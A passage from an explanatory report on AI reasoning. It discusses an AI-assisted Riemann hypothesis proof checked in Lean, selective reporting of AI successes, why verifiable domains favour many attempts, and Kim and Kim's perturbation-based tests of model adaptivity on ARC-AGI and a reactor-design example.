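These proofs are extremely strong evidence against recall or any fixed template. They are also long chains of steps that depend on one another, which is what this report means by reasoning. But the reasoning in the Riemann proof belongs to a system that included Claude, Lean and a mathematician, not to a model alone. Without Lean to identify the lines that fail, a proof of 17 million lines would almost certainly contain mistakes.

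### What carries over to ordinary questions

Even a model that could help to prove the Riemann hypothesis might fail on a question about a chemical reactor or a contract, for two reasons.

The public rarely hears about failures. A company can announce the same ten solved problems whether it tried twenty or a thousand. The ten proofs show what its systems can do, but someone with an ordinary question needs to know how often they succeed. Researchers who report every attempt give a better idea of this. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) describes how mathematicians tried the AI system AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. It slightly improved on the best known result for 23, matched it for 36 and fell short on eight. Ansari and colleagues gave several open problems in theoretical physics to agents of the kind that had succeeded in mathematics, and the agents didn't fully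 solve any of them.

Selection is a weaker explanation for the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, points out that AI might earlier have been solving famous problems that happened to be easy for it. But he notes that people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance, more often than any other problem, as a sign of dangerously advanced AI.

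The other reason is that proofs are unusually easy to check. Suppose each attempt at a proof has a probability $q$ of being right, and attempts are independent. With a reliable checker, the chance of finding a correct proof in $N$ attempts is

$$1-(1-q)^N.$$

If only one attempt in a thousand is right, 5,000 attempts will include at least one correct proof 99.3% of the time, and the checker will find it. Without a checker, the user gets one attempt, which is wrong 99.9% of the time. Real systems do much better because they learn from failed attempts, but they also need something to detect the failures.

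Nothing like Lean exists for medicine or law. A doctor may wait weeks to see whether a patient recovers, and even then the patient might have recovered without the treatment. Lawyers can check that a case exists and that a quotation is accurate, but two competent judges may disagree about what the case implies. Physics is somewhere in between. Other people can repeat a calculation, but the corrected solutions in TheoPhysEval show that specialists make mistakes too. Yudkowsky expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to make AI very good "at anything you can definitely test". If he is right, progress could be slower on questions that can't be definitely tested.

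This doesn't mean that models reason worse about medicine than about mathematics. Most medical and legal questions take far fewer steps of reasoning than the Riemann hypothesis, and a model that gets nine ordinary questions in ten right hardly needs thousands of attempts. But only tests on such questions can measure its success rate on them. A proof starts from exact definitions, while a patient or client may leave out the decisive fact, and the diagnostic failures described earlier often began with such an omission.

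### Testing whether a model adapts

New problems differ from old ones in many ways at once, so when a model solves one, it is seldom clear what the model changed to do so. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency*, propose changing one thing at a time and measuring whether the model's behaviour changes to match. They call this adaptivity and distinguish two kinds. A model adapts across tasks when it uses a learned idea on a new problem, and within a task when it revises a hypothesis that new evidence contradicts.

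Their example is ARC-AGI, a series of puzzle benchmarks. In the first two versions, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other and applies it to a new grid. To test adaptation across tasks, researchers would make two kinds of variant. The first would change the colours or positions but keep the rule, so the solution should change in a predictable way. The second would keep the appearance but change the rule, so a model that repeats its old solution would fail. Both kinds are necessary because a model could pass a test of stability by ignoring every change, or seem sensitive by reacting to every change.

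In symbols, an evaluator specifies the relevant structure $C$ of a task, changes it by $\Delta C$ and compares this with the change $\Delta B$ in the model's behaviour. For adaptation within a task, the evaluator changes the evidence by $\Delta E$ and looks for a chain

$$\Delta E \rightarrow \Delta Z \rightarrow \Delta B,$$

where $Z$ is something observable that the model commits to along the way, such as a hypothesis, a plan or a program.

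For example, a model has designed a 200-litre stirred tank for 80% conversion, but the tester reports that the plant achieves only 73%. The reaction may be slower than expected, or about a tenth of the liquid may bypass the tank, and both explanations fit equally well. The tester then makes two copies of the conversation. In one, a dye test shows that a tenth of the dye reaches the outlet at once, so the model should revise its assumption about the flow and keep the rate constant. In the other, no dye arrives early, so the model should lower the rate constant and keep its assumption about the flow. A third copy could mention that someone has repainted the tank, which should not change the model's analysis.

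The third version of ARC-AGI suits this kind of test because it is interactive. The solver acts in an unfamiliar environment, observes what happens and has to work out the rules. Success alone is weak evidence of adaptation, because a solver can also succeed by guessing repeatedly. If there are five possible rules and a solver guesses at random without remembering which have failed, it has a 67% chance of finding the right one within five tries and a 99% chance within twenty. A solver that never retries a failed rule needs at most five. Kim and Kim therefore want researchers to fix or report the number of attempts, and to check that a model changes the part of its hypothesis that the evidence contradicts.

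The paper gives worked examples but no comparison of models, so it is too early to know how much the method would reveal. The method also shares a weakness with other perturbation tests, because a change meant to be irrelevant may make a puzzle harder or add a clue.
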